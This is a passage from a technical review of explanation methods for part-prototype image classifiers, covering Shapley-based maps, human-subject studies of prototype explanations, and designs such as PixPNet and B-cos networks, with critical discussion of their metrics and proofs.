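ProtoPFaith approximates the Shapley values with Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), which Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) introduced in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*.

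DASP considers random subsets of a fixed size k. For each pixel i, it estimates how much the average distance changes when i joins such a subset, then averages over different sizes:

credit of pixel i ≈ average over k of [ expected distance with i and k other pixels − expected distance with only the k others ]

This would equal the Shapley value if the expected distances were exact and the average covered every subset size. DASP approximates the expected distances without generating the subsets. It treats the input to each first-layer unit as normally distributed, then calculates how each later layer changes the mean and variance.

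The variance is needed because networks are not linear. A common operation, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If a unit's input has a mean of 0 and never varies, the output is 0, but if the input follows a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is about 0.40.

Ancona and colleagues supplied the formulas for standard layers, and Wolf and colleagues derived those for ReLU1 and the squared distance. The expected squared distance is:

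sum over entries of [ variance of the entry + (mean of the entry − prototype's entry)² ]

For example, if the prototype's entry is 0.7, an entry with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A final formula estimates the smallest distance among the cells.

Wolf and colleagues used 32 network evaluations per input feature, or about 1.6 million per photograph if each pixel counts as one feature. Each image took around 90 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor.

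### What the Shapley maps looked like

Wolf and colleagues applied ProtoPFaith to photographs of birds and dogs and to chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. On birds, the Shapley maps covered most of the image, but the bird's outline or parts such as the head, tail and beak stood out. On dogs, the maps also spread across the whole photograph but emphasised the hair around the face.

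On X-rays, nearly all of ProtoPNet's prototype maps highlighted the background. The Shapley maps concentrated on the body and showed parts of the lung, but all the prototypes also encoded general anatomy such as the heart and spine. The maps of a test image were similar for most prototypes, and the prototypes did not correspond one-to-one to signs of pneumonia.

The researchers also found many duplicate prototypes. ProtoPNet's training doesn't prevent prototypes of the same class from becoming identical. One X-ray network with 14 prototypes had only three distinct vectors, one for one class and two for the other. It still reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 79.8% on test images. Developers can find such duplicates without Shapley values by comparing the stored vectors.

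The maps are harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's, as Wolf and colleagues concede, and attribution is spread so widely that the software can't crop out a patch to represent the prototype. But they argue that fine detail can be valuable in medicine. For example, their maps could leave out the ribs in front of a diseased area.

### How much does the thousandfold improvement mean?

For the main comparison, Wolf and colleagues used a deletion test that replaced pixels with zeros and was scored by the area over the perturbation curve. The distance to the prototype grows as pixels are removed, and the test subtracts it from the original distance, so more negative scores are better.

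| Images | Backbone | ProtoPNet's map | ProtoPFaith's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNeXt50 | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | ResNeXt50 | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | ConvNet | −0.0014 | −8.82 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet | −0.00001 | −31.91 |

ProtoPFaith's score was more than a thousand times as large for every network Wolf and colleagues tested, including four others on birds and dogs. However, the ratios are hard to interpret. The ratio in the last row is more than two million to one, for the network whose prototypes had collapsed into three vectors, and they attribute the larger gap to the duplicates. As printed, their formula also divides the sum of the changes by the number of classes, prototypes and steps added together instead of by the number of terms, so the scores are not average changes in distance. This doesn't affect the comparison within a row.

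The deletion test evaluates Wolf and colleagues' modified networks, not the original ProtoPNet. The modified networks drop the logarithm from the similarity score. Shapley values don't require this change, since they can explain any score, including the original similarity, but it simplifies the approximation because DASP needs a formula for the mean and variance after every operation. Someone who wants to explain an existing ProtoPNet would still have to adapt it first, and the explanation would then describe the adapted version.

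The approximation adds another uncertainty because DASP treats the units in a layer as independent, although neighbouring cells depend on many of the same pixels. This matters when ProtoPFaith estimates the smallest distance. Suppose two cells have the same average distance, each with a standard deviation of 1. The smaller of the two distances is on average 0.56 below their shared mean if they vary independently, but equal to it if they always rise and fall together. With 49 related cells, assuming independence could therefore make the expected best match look closer than it is.

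Ancona and colleagues found that DASP was more accurate than other fast methods on three small tasks, whose inputs were 18 medical measurements, DNA sequences of 200 letters and handwritten digits of 784 pixels. They also state that DASP, unlike methods that sample subsets, is not guaranteed to reach the exact values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) likewise describes DASP as less biased than DeepLIFT, a faster alternative, but does not call it exact. ProtoPFaith applies DASP to far deeper networks with over 50,000 pixels. Calling the maps faithful in the strict, axiomatic sense assumes that the approximation is still accurate at that scale. A quick check would be to add up the credits and compare the total with the actual difference in distance between the photograph and the baseline.

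The test is also narrow because Wolf and colleagues scored each map only on the training photograph that supplied the prototype. The original distance for that photograph is exactly zero, so damaging the image can only leave the distance unchanged or increase it. Users mostly need explanations of new photographs, which match the prototype imperfectly, and a map could be less accurate for those.

The test is also partly circular, because both it and ProtoPFaith replace pixels with zeros. The problem is most serious for X-rays, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a zero is black. The background of an X-ray is usually black already, so deleting the background that ProtoPNet highlighted would change almost nothing, whether or not the network used it. The problem is less serious for birds and dogs, because Wolf and colleagues normalised the colours in those images, which makes zero close to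 an average colour.

The appendix doesn't settle these questions. It reports scores for more backbones and shows more maps, but it compares ProtoPFaith only with ProtoPNet's own map, not with a random pixel order, PRP or gradient methods. A random order would be especially informative because ProtoPFaith's top pixels can be scattered over the whole photograph, while ProtoPNet's are close together. Scattered damage might disturb the network more, regardless of which pixels it affects.

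The results of Xu-Darme and colleagues help with this last doubt, since their random map also scattered the damage and did worse than the enlarged map. They also suggest a much smaller advantage for pixel attributions. On the prototypes' own photographs, with ProtoPNet, ResNet50 and birds, 39% of the similarity remained after deleting the enlarged map's pixels and 31% after deleting PRP's. Converted back through the logarithm, these correspond to squared distances from the prototype of roughly 0.03 and 0.06, so the squared distance was about twice as large with PRP. PRP and ProtoPFaith are different methods, and the networks differed too, so the gap could still be larger for Shapley values. Testing this would require running both methods on the same network, with a random order and a replacement colour that neither method used to compute its map.

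## Which explanations can people understand and use?

Researchers need experiments with people to find out how much harder Shapley maps are to read than ProtoPNet's boxes, and whether people can use the boxes at all.

Such experiments have measured different things. Researchers can ask people which explanation they prefer, or whether a prototype's patch looks like the patch it matched. They can hide the network's answer and see whether people can work it out from the explanation, a test called forward simulation. They can also check whether people make better decisions, for example by accepting the network's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. A birdwatcher might like the box around the woodpecker's head and agree that the two heads look alike, but still be unable to tell when the network has named the wrong species.

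### What users of a bird app asked for

For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to ornithologists, and from people who had barely heard of AI to people who worked with it. In hour-long sessions, they gave their opinions on four kinds of explanation: heat maps, similar example photographs, named concepts and prototypes. They preferred concepts and prototypes, which both explain a decision in terms of parts of the bird, and found them similar to how people reason.

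The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so the explanations were mock-ups. No model computation produced them, so they couldn't misrepresent one. The interviews therefore show which format people like when its content makes sense. Real prototypes can make less sense. For example, Nauta and colleagues found that a prototype showing a red eye responded mainly to stripes.

The interviews are more informative about what people would do with an explanation. Users wanted to decide when to trust the app, learn to identify birds themselves, take photographs the app could recognise more easily, and give the developers useful feedback. An explanation can help people learn to identify birds if it is right about birds, even if the model used something else, but the other three purposes require it to be right about the model. For example, if the app boxes the head but the score depended on the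 background, retaking the photograph with a sharper head won't help.

Doctors have similar needs, according to earlier studies that Kim and colleagues describe. In one, clinicians wanted to know which features a risk model used, and in another they also wanted to know the general strengths and limits of a diagnostic model. Pathologists who tried a tool for finding similar medical images often repurposed its controls to find out how the search worked and whether a mistake was theirs or the tool's. These studies didn't test part-prototype networks, although Nauta and Seifert list such networks for X-rays, MRI scans, mammograms and CT scans. The experiments on prototype explanations described below recruited mostly online workers.

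### Spotting wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with the same lead author, used explanations from real models. Its 950 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and each of its 19 experiments had 50 people. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics.

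HIVE compares ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two kinds of heat map, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM highlights the image regions that contributed to an already trained network's prediction. BagNet is itself a network that uses evidence from small regions of the image, and its score for a class is the sum of the values in that class's heat map.

The researchers had to simplify the prototype explanations. For ProtoPNet, they showed the matched pairs of patches and left out most of the technical detail. The ProtoTree had 511 branching points and needed up to ten decisions for one photograph. This overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. The researchers also hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

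In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The results for bird photographs were:

| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Difference (points) | 5.2 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 3.2 |

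People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. With 50 participants and the spread they report, ProtoPNet's 53.6% is not clearly different from chance, but the figures for GradCAM and ProtoTree are clearly above 50%. The study also had no group that saw predictions without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. People may simply tend to accept a computer's answer, with or without an explanation.

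The difference between the first two rows matters more to someone who has to act on the prediction. Suppose a ProtoPNet is right 80% of the time and users accept its answers at the rates in the table. Out of 100 predictions, they would accept on average 58.6 of the 80 correct ones and 10.7 of the 20 wrong ones. About 84.5% of the accepted answers would be correct, compared with 80% if users accepted everything. However, users would also reject about 21 correct answers. With GradCAM, 81.2% of the accepted answers would be correct.

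### Four explanations side by side

HIVE's main test, the distinction task, reduces the effect of people's general tendency to say yes. Participants saw one photograph and four possible classes, each with an explanation, and picked the class they thought was correct. For the heat maps, they also picked the class they thought the model had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

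| Birds | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the correct class when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Found the correct class when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Found the model's answer when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Found the model's answer when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

When the model was wrong, GradCAM users still identified its predicted class about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they identified the correct class no more often than chance. The maps gave them some information about the model's prediction but did not help them judge whether it was correct.

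BagNet's result bears most directly on the conflict between faithfulness and readability. Each class's map adds up to that class's score by construction, so participants only had to pick the map with the most red to find the model's answer. They did this half the time when the model was right and hardly more often than chance when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes look alike to people. An exact explanation of a score can therefore be of little use to a reader if the explanations of competing scores look almost the same.

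GradCAM's lead of almost 17 points over ProtoPNet is larger than sampling error would explain, and participants finished its studies in about half the time (an average of 6.9 minutes, versus 13.6). These results seem to conflict with Merlin users' preference for prototypes. But the explanations came from different networks and used different interfaces. GradCAM also marks broad regions, so its results don't show that people could use a dense pixel attribution such as Wolf and colleagues' Shapley maps.

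ProtoTree did worst, although participants understood decision trees. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, but judged ProtoTree's own predictions correctly only 53.6% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Asking them to point out the first step they disagreed with made no difference (52.8%). They probably had difficulty deciding whether a prototype was present in the photograph.

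Kim and colleagues also compared people's similarity ratings with the models' own scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was practically zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was significant. A negative correlation would indicate agreement here, presumably because rank 1 is the closest match. They interpret these results as evidence of a gap between human and machine similarity, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-values are consistent with a calculation on about ten data points, which is too few to distinguish even a correlation of −0.52 from chance.

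People's opinions of the explanations were more favourable than their results. On a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good, they rated their own understanding of the method at an average of 3.7 after reading about it, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after seeing how they had done. They also said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate than one with them, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. They therefore valued explanations most where an undetected error would do the most harm, although the explanations had given them little help in detecting errors.

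Automatic scores could not replace tests with people. For GradCAM, participants' confidence was almost uncorrelated with how well the heat map lined up with the object. Kim and colleagues note that Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores poorly predicted human performance when people judged predictions from explanations.

### Can people follow the scoring sheet?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE's design. They note that it covers only two part-prototype networks and tests them on one set of photographs. They also distrust fine-grained ratings, because people differ in what they mean by a given level of confidence. The objection to ratings applies to the agreement task and the similarity ratings but not to the distinction task, where people chose one of four options. Finally,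 they object that HIVE judged people's answers against the correct species when those people couldn't tell 200 species apart. This was deliberate, however, and people often want an explanation because they don't know the answer.

Two other objections are more serious. First, HIVE hid the similarity values and sorted the prototypes by class, whereas the network weighs all of them together. This removed the scoring sheet, the most accurate part of a ProtoPNet explanation. Second, HIVE used the standard boxes, which can mislead people in another way. Davoodi and colleagues show a case in which the similarity map highlights scattered bits of background, but the rectangle around them also includes the object. A user would see a reasonable patch of the object and not suspect that the map had highlighted the background. Davoodi and colleagues therefore outlined only the area where the map exceeded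 70%. These outlines follow the map more closely, but the map is still the enlarged grid and still has the problems caused by receptive fields.

The researchers trained six part-prototype networks on photographs of birds, cars, and members of the cat and dog families. Besides the networks already discussed, these included Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have pieces that can shift position, and SPARROW, which adds training terms to make prototypes more distinct and narrower in scope. For comparison, the researchers also included ACE, which extracts visual concepts from a dataset but does not classify images. Mechanical Turk workers needed a perfect score on a qualifying test, and two of every ten questions were attention checks.

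In the first experiment, workers judged whether an outlined patch was a good prototype. The second showed them a prototype beside the region it had matched in a new photograph and asked whether the two were conceptually close. Workers saw two items at a time and could accept either, both or neither. (Earlier rounds, in which they had to choose one of the two, gave broadly similar rankings.)

In the third experiment, workers saw a photograph's ten strongest matches in order, each with a relative confidence and a number representing the class. They had to say which class the network had chosen.

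| Method | Prototype accepted | Prototype and match judged alike | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The middle column shows that people rejected the likeness more often than they accepted it for every method, which is a problem for explanations that rely on one thing looking like another. The later designs did not clearly improve on ProtoPNet. TesNet's lead of 2.6 points is within sampling error if each method received an equal share of the judgements, or about 570. However, the experiment had no upper reference point, such as pairs of patches that experts had matched by hand, so some of the rejections may only show that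 the workers were strict.

Davoodi and colleagues give a reason to expect prototypes to look unlike the image regions they match. A network can classify an image correctly as long as the image is closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if it isn't close to any of them. With a single prototype for each of the seven classes of cats and dogs, TesNet still classified about 88% of photographs correctly, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

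People predicted 96% of ProtoPNet's answers even though they thought fewer than half of its matches looked alike, probably because they could see the class numbers. The instructions said that the AI chooses a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes are. Someone who picked the number that appeared most often near the top of the list would usually be right without looking at the birds. When HIVE withheld the scores and class names, people found the correct class in only 54.5% of the cases that ProtoPNet had classified correctly. The tasks aren't identical, but the contrast suggests that people can follow the network's arithmetic and have trouble comparing its images.

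The arithmetic often failed with ProtoPool, which shares each prototype between several classes. Workers saw three class numbers for each match and correctly predicted fewer than half of the network's answers. These were also its easiest cases, because the study included only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to produce the network's original answer. For ProtoPool, only 12% of bird photographs qualified.

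### Finding the region that the model matched

A prediction task can also rely on pictures alone. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) showed people several patches that represented one prototype and asked them to find the matching region in a new image. They ran this test on their own network, also called DisParQ, and on two earlier models, PIP-Net and CFM. CFM learns a large dictionary of visual concepts and names them with words.

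DisParQ learns 1,024 prototypes, without class labels, from the feature vectors of a large pretrained image network that stays fixed. For each image, it selects at most 16 prototypes and assigns every location to exactly one of them. It also records a code for how each part looks in that image, so two kinds of wheel can share a prototype but have different codes. A second network, the decoder, reconstructs the original network's overall summary of the image from only the prototypes' identities, their locations and these codes. A classifier using the reconstructed summary reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% using the original summary.

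The study had 120 participants, recruited through the platform Clickworker, who answered two types of question. In one, they rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a prototype's patches showed the same feature. In the other, they chose one of four lettered regions of a new image, or none of them, and the correct answer was the region where the model had located the prototype. Each participant answered 21 questions of each type, with seven prototypes from each model in random order and no indication of which model they came from.

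| Correct region chosen | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| PartImageNet (varied objects) | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| All | 69.1% | 60.1% | 51.5% |

With all three models, people did much better than guessing, which would give 25% at most. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes as the most consistent overall, but the ratings did not match how well people located the prototypes. Ratings alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about both birds and PartImageNet. DisParQ's largest advantage in ratings was on birds, where people were only slightly, and not significantly, better at locating its prototypes than PIP-Net's. On PartImageNet, people gave all three models similarly low ratings, yet this was where DisParQ helped them most in finding the region.

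The sample of prototypes was small. Each of the three versions of the questionnaire included seven prototypes per model, for a total of 21 per model for each type of question. The statistical tests compare participants, so they indicate whether other people would respond the same way to these prototypes. They are weaker evidence of how people would respond to the rest of the 1,024.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the region that the model's map assigned to the prototype, even if the evidence came from elsewhere. DisParQ's decoder receives the locations shown to the user, which is an advantage over a box drawn after the decision. But the locations come from the vectors of a vision transformer, which can each contain information from the whole image, so a participant who finds the right region has predicted the map but may not have identified the pixels that the model used.

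Pardyl and colleagues separately check how much the prediction depends on the prototypes by removing one at a time and decoding the rest. The four most important prototypes accounted for 56% to 100% of the total positive effect on the class score. This deletion test, applied to prototypes instead of pixels, supports the claim that a few prototypes drive the decision, but it doesn't test what each one responds to. They warn that visually coherent concepts may still encode misleading correlations in the data.

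### Prototypes made by an image generator

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures even further from the classifier's training data. It explains an existing classifier without any real photographs, for cases such as medical data that can't be shared. It first recombines the classifier's feature channels so that each new channel responds, as far as possible, to one visual concept. It then adjusts the text input of an image generator until the generated pictures activate that channel strongly and the others weakly. The user sees these pictures with boxes around the parts that activate the channel most.

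In an online questionnaire, people chose between two explanations of an image, one based on classes the network had activated strongly and one based on random classes. They chose correctly 73% of the time on ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%. The paper lists 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, two earlier methods that take their prototypes from real images, and reports lower accuracy on birds, whose species look much more alike.

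The comparison is hard to trust. Borycki and colleagues don't report how many people took part, and the p-value for the 73% is consistent with only about 60 to 80 answers. The spread listed for InfoDisent (0.15) is far too small for individual right-or-wrong answers, while ProDG's (0.44) matches what such answers would give. The two figures probably summarise different things.

When people ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision, ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85 (lower is better), followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. The paper reports that ProDG differed significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. That can't be right, because the test applies the same threshold to every difference in average rank, and ProDG's rank is further from EPIC's than from InfoDisent's.

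Participants also couldn't judge whether an explanation reflected the model's decision, since they couldn't see the model. The paper's guarantee of faithfulness doesn't establish this either. It means only that the classifier's predictions stay the same, because the last layer exactly reverses the recombination of the channels. A random recombination of the same mathematical kind would also leave every prediction unchanged, even if its pictures were meaningless. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the generator, which may be unable to draw a concept it has never learned.

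### When people approve of a patch in the wrong place

None of these experiments varied how readable an explanation was while also measuring how faithfully it showed where the evidence came from. The nearest substitute is to compare studies that used the same designs. Four networks appear both in Davoodi and colleagues' experiments and in Sacha and colleagues' attack on the pixels outside the box:

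| Network | Prototype accepted by people | Match judged alike by people | Similarity drop under attack | Box change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 3.4% | 16.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | 6.5% | 27.7 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 23.7% | 24.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 11.2% | 31.8 |

TesNet did best in all four columns of the table, and the order of the networks for likeness is the same as their order for the stability of the box. If more readable explanations were less accurate about location, the networks that people liked best should instead have depended most on pixels outside the box. A possible reason for the result is that people can see the feature that caused a match when it is inside the box, whereas the two patches may have nothing visible in common when the match depends on something outside. But the table covers only four networks,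 the backbones and photographs differed, and with several columns to compare, one of them could easily agree by chance.

Workers in Davoodi and colleagues' study accepted 89.6% of ProtoTree's prototypes. But when Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted the pixels that ProtoTree's enlarged maps ranked highest, the similarity score fell hardly more than when they deleted random pixels. Xu-Darme's team used a different backbone and tested matches in new photographs, while Davoodi's workers judged the prototypes in their training photographs. Even so, people's approval of a prototype evidently doesn't guarantee that the highlighted pixels affected the score.

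It couldn't guarantee this, because the question that the workers answered tested plausibility. The instructions defined a good patch as one that shows identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. Workers were to imagine someone pointing to the patch as the reason for calling the image a bird or a car, and to consider whether they would agree. In Gautam and colleagues' horse photographs, a patch that showed the photographer's watermark would have failed this test even though the network used the watermark, while a patch that showed the horse's head would have passed. A developer who chose between displays by such ratings would favour the one that hid the problem. HIVE's agreement task suggests that users wouldn't notice, since participants accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw.

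A better test would make people's answers depend on what the model does. Nauta and Seifert recommend counterfactual simulation, in which people see an image, the model's output and the explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of the image. They report that Hase and Bansal found prototypes helpful in such a test, although those prototypes were whole examples and the data were text and tables.

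For a part-prototype network, a researcher could show people the box around a woodpecker's head and ask whether the match would survive a change of background. People who understand what the box is meant to show will answer correctly if it is accurate and incorrectly if it is misplaced. Xu-Darme and colleagues' method would allow a fair comparison because it crops patches from pixel attributions. Two groups could each see a pair of patches in the same format, with only the accuracy of the location differing between groups.

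## Can a network be built so that its prototype explanations are accurate?

Cropping patches from a pixel attribution corrects the displayed image but does not change the network. If a match depends on the whole woodpecker and half the background, no small patch can represent it accurately. Several teams have therefore changed the network itself. Sacha and colleagues proposed training with an alignment loss and masking, which reduces the influence of distant pixels but does not rule it out. The designs below try to make explanations accurate by construction, though each involves a trade-off.

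### Limiting what a cell can depend on

Carmichael and colleagues' network, PixPNet, removes the cause of the misplaced box by keeping only the earlier layers of a standard backbone, where each cell of the feature grid still depends on a limited square of the image. The software finds this square exactly by tracing every layer's windows back to the input. The displayed patch is the whole square that the best-matching cell depends on, in both the new photograph and the training photograph.

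Pixels outside the square can't affect the cell's vector, so changing them can't lower the prototype's similarity. Such changes can only raise it, by giving another cell a better match. An attack on the pixels outside the box, like the one Sacha and colleagues ran, could not reduce the similarity if it left this square unchanged.

Making the prototype explanations accurate lowers the network's classification accuracy. Carmichael and colleagues first trained many architectures on a small subset of ImageNet to find layers that combined a small receptive field with good accuracy, then built PixPNets from the best candidates. The table below shows the results on uncropped CUB-200-2011 photographs. The values in the column for a central cell are calculated from the window sizes of each network's layers.

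| Backbone | Last layer kept | Mean receptive field | Square behind a central cell (pixels) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | fourth pooling | 9.7% | 76 × 76 | 75.3% |
| VGG13 | fifth pooling | 33.5% | 156 × 156 | 78.1% |
| VGG16 | fourth pooling | 15.7% | 100 × 100 | 76.4% |
| VGG16 | fifth pooling | 52.5% | 212 × 212 | 79.8% |
| VGG19 | fourth pooling | 22.8% | 124 × 124 | 77.1% |
| VGG19 | fifth pooling | 70.4% | whole image | 80.1% |
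| ResNeXt | third stage | 100% | whole image | 81.8% |

Cutting the same backbone one pooling layer earlier lowers accuracy by about three points (2.8, 3.4 and 3.0 in the three comparisons). These drops are a better guide to the effect of a smaller receptive field than the full range from 75.3% to 81.8%, which mixes different backbones, although the earlier cut also removes some layers. Accuracy also depends on the architecture. A ResNet18 with a mean receptive field of 15.4% reached only 57.2%, far below the VGG16 with almost the same receptive field.

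The mean receptive field also makes the larger versions seem more local than they are. Cells near the border lower the mean because part of their field falls outside the image. In the version with a mean of 52.5%, a central cell depends on 212 by 212 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph, or about 90% of it. The patch shown for a match in the middle of the picture, where the bird usually is, would therefore cover nearly the whole photograph.

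Carmichael and colleagues claim that PixPNet is the only part-prototype network that truly localises to object parts. The claim is reasonable for the versions cut at the fourth pooling layer, which have accuracies of 75.3% to 77.1%, but not for the most accurate version, which uses ResNeXt and has a mean receptive field of 100%. They list this version as meeting their requirement that prototypes localise to parts, although they criticise earlier networks for having receptive fields this large. Its exact patch is the entire photograph, which accurately covers everything that could have affected the match but gives the user no useful information.

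These accuracies aren't directly comparable with ProtoPNet's, because PixPNet had neither the cropped photographs nor the influence of test images on training.

### How well the exact squares do on the ordering test

PixPNet's heat map assigns each cell's similarity to the cell's whole square and keeps the highest value where squares overlap. Carmichael and colleagues compared this map with the usual enlarged map in the relevance ordering test, which restores pixels in ranked order. They included PRP only for the ResNets because PRP's code supports no other backbones.

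| Backbone and mean receptive field | Measure | PixPNet's map | Enlarged map | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, 9.7% | area under curve | 0.97 | 0.88 | – |
| | pixels needed for recovery | 13.0% | 84.1% | – |
| VGG16, 52.5% | area under curve | 0.90 | 0.82 | – |
| | pixels needed for recovery | 32.0% | 55.5% | – |
| ResNet18, 15.4% | area under curve | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| | pixels needed for recovery | 4.1% | 96.8% | 25.4% |
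| ResNet50, 69.8% | area under curve | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| | pixels needed for recovery | 72.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

PixPNet's map scored better than the enlarged map on both measures for all ten backbones tested. Much of the very large gap in recovery follows from the design. PixPNet's map ranks all the pixels in the winning cell's square first, and once the tester has restored them, the cell's vector is exactly what it was, whatever the remaining pixels contain. If the enlarged map leaves a few of the square's pixels until late, the similarity may stay slightly below its original value for most of the test. The area under the curve is less sensitive to the last few pixels. On that measure, the enlarged map for VGG13 reached 0.88, compared with 0.97 for PixPNet's map.

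Some recovery figures also exceed the mean receptive field, which should be the limit for a faithful map. The VGG13 needed 13.0% of the image, while its mean receptive field is 9.7%. Part of the excess arises because central cells have larger receptive fields than border cells, but even a central cell's 76 by 76 square covers only 11.5% of the image.

PRP's result on ResNet50 is surprising because it did worse than the enlarged map, whereas in the deletion test of Xu-Darme and colleagues it did better on a ProtoPNet with the same kind of backbone. The two results come from different networks, and the tests measure different things. The deletion test removed at most 2% of the pixels from an intact photograph, which favors maps that find a few influential pixels. Restoring pixels to an image of random noise favors maps that find everything the match depends on.

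The version with a 100% receptive field has no ordering result. Each cell's square is the whole image, so the map would give every pixel the same value.

This is an extreme case of a limitation of all PixPNet maps. Every pixel in the winning square gets the same value, so the map can't show whether the match came from the crown, the eye or the branch behind the head. The square marks everywhere the evidence could have come from, while the ordinary box is an estimate of where it did come from and may be wrong.

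Smaller squares also came with lower stability. Huang and colleagues' stability score measures whether a prototype stays on the same body parts after random noise is added. The VGG19 version with a 70.4% field scored 64.2, while the VGG13 version with a 9.7% field scored 45.0. This drop of nearly 20 points is large on this scale, though Carmichael and colleagues call it marginal. It may be because a cell with little context resembles more cells elsewhere in the photograph, so noise can more easily change which cell best matches the prototype.

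### Making contributions add up to the pixels

B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, allow every cell to depend on the whole image but restrict the arithmetic so that an output can be traced back to the pixels. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) builds a prototype-like classifier on them.

An ordinary network unit multiplies its inputs x by weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos unit first scales the weights to length 1, then shrinks the result according to how well the inputs and weights align:

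output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w · x)

Here cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 1 this is an ordinary unit. Wolf and colleagues use B = 2. For weights of (0.8, 0.6) and two inputs of equal length, the outputs are:

| Inputs | Ordinary output | Cosine | B-cos output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 4.8 | 0.96 | 4.61 |
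| (4, −3) | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The output falls by 4% for the well-aligned inputs and by 72% for the poorly aligned ones. A unit can therefore produce a strong output only when its weights resemble its inputs, and training pushes the weights to resemble them. This is why B-cos maps tend to look like recognisable features instead of noise.

The contributions add up because the cosine is just a number once the inputs are known. For the inputs (3, 4), the unit behaves like a linear unit with weights of 0.96 × (0.8, 0.6), or about (0.77, 0.58). Each input then contributes 2.30, and the two contributions add up to the output of 4.61. The network has no bias terms or standard nonlinear steps that would break the sum. Each layer is thus a matrix whose entries depend on the image, and multiplying the matrices gives a single matrix for the whole network:

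output = W(x) × x

A pixel's credit is its value times its entry in W(x). One pass through the network produces the map, which takes far less computation than ProtoPFaith's Shapley estimates. Each pixel has six colour values: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of these. A black pixel therefore has three values of 1 and can get credit, which it cannot in a Shapley map with a black baseline.

### What the proof holds fixed

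Wolf and colleagues argue that these maps satisfy the same six axioms as exact Shapley values. Their proof treats W(x) as fixed for the image being explained, although they acknowledge that it differs between images. Completeness holds despite this variation, because each image's credits add up to the output for that image.

The proof of sensitivity fails because it treats the image-dependent matrix as fixed. Suppose a B-cos unit has weights of (1, 0) and inputs of (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6, so the output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the inputs get credits of 1.8 and 0. If the second input fell to 0, the cosine would rise to 1 and the output to 3. The second input therefore lowers the output by 1.2 but gets no credit, because its effect comes through the cosine, which is part of the matrix. The argument for implementation invariance has a similar gap, since two networks could give the same output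 for every image but have different image-dependent matrices.

A B-cos map exactly describes one calculation, the multiplication of the image by a matrix, but not how the image determined that matrix. So to find out what would happen if the background changed, a user still has to change it and run the network again.

The raw credits add up to the score, but the colours shown to the user do not. The colour display leaves out negative contributions, sets each pixel's opacity by the size of its weights instead of its contribution, and smooths the result.

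### Whole images instead of parts

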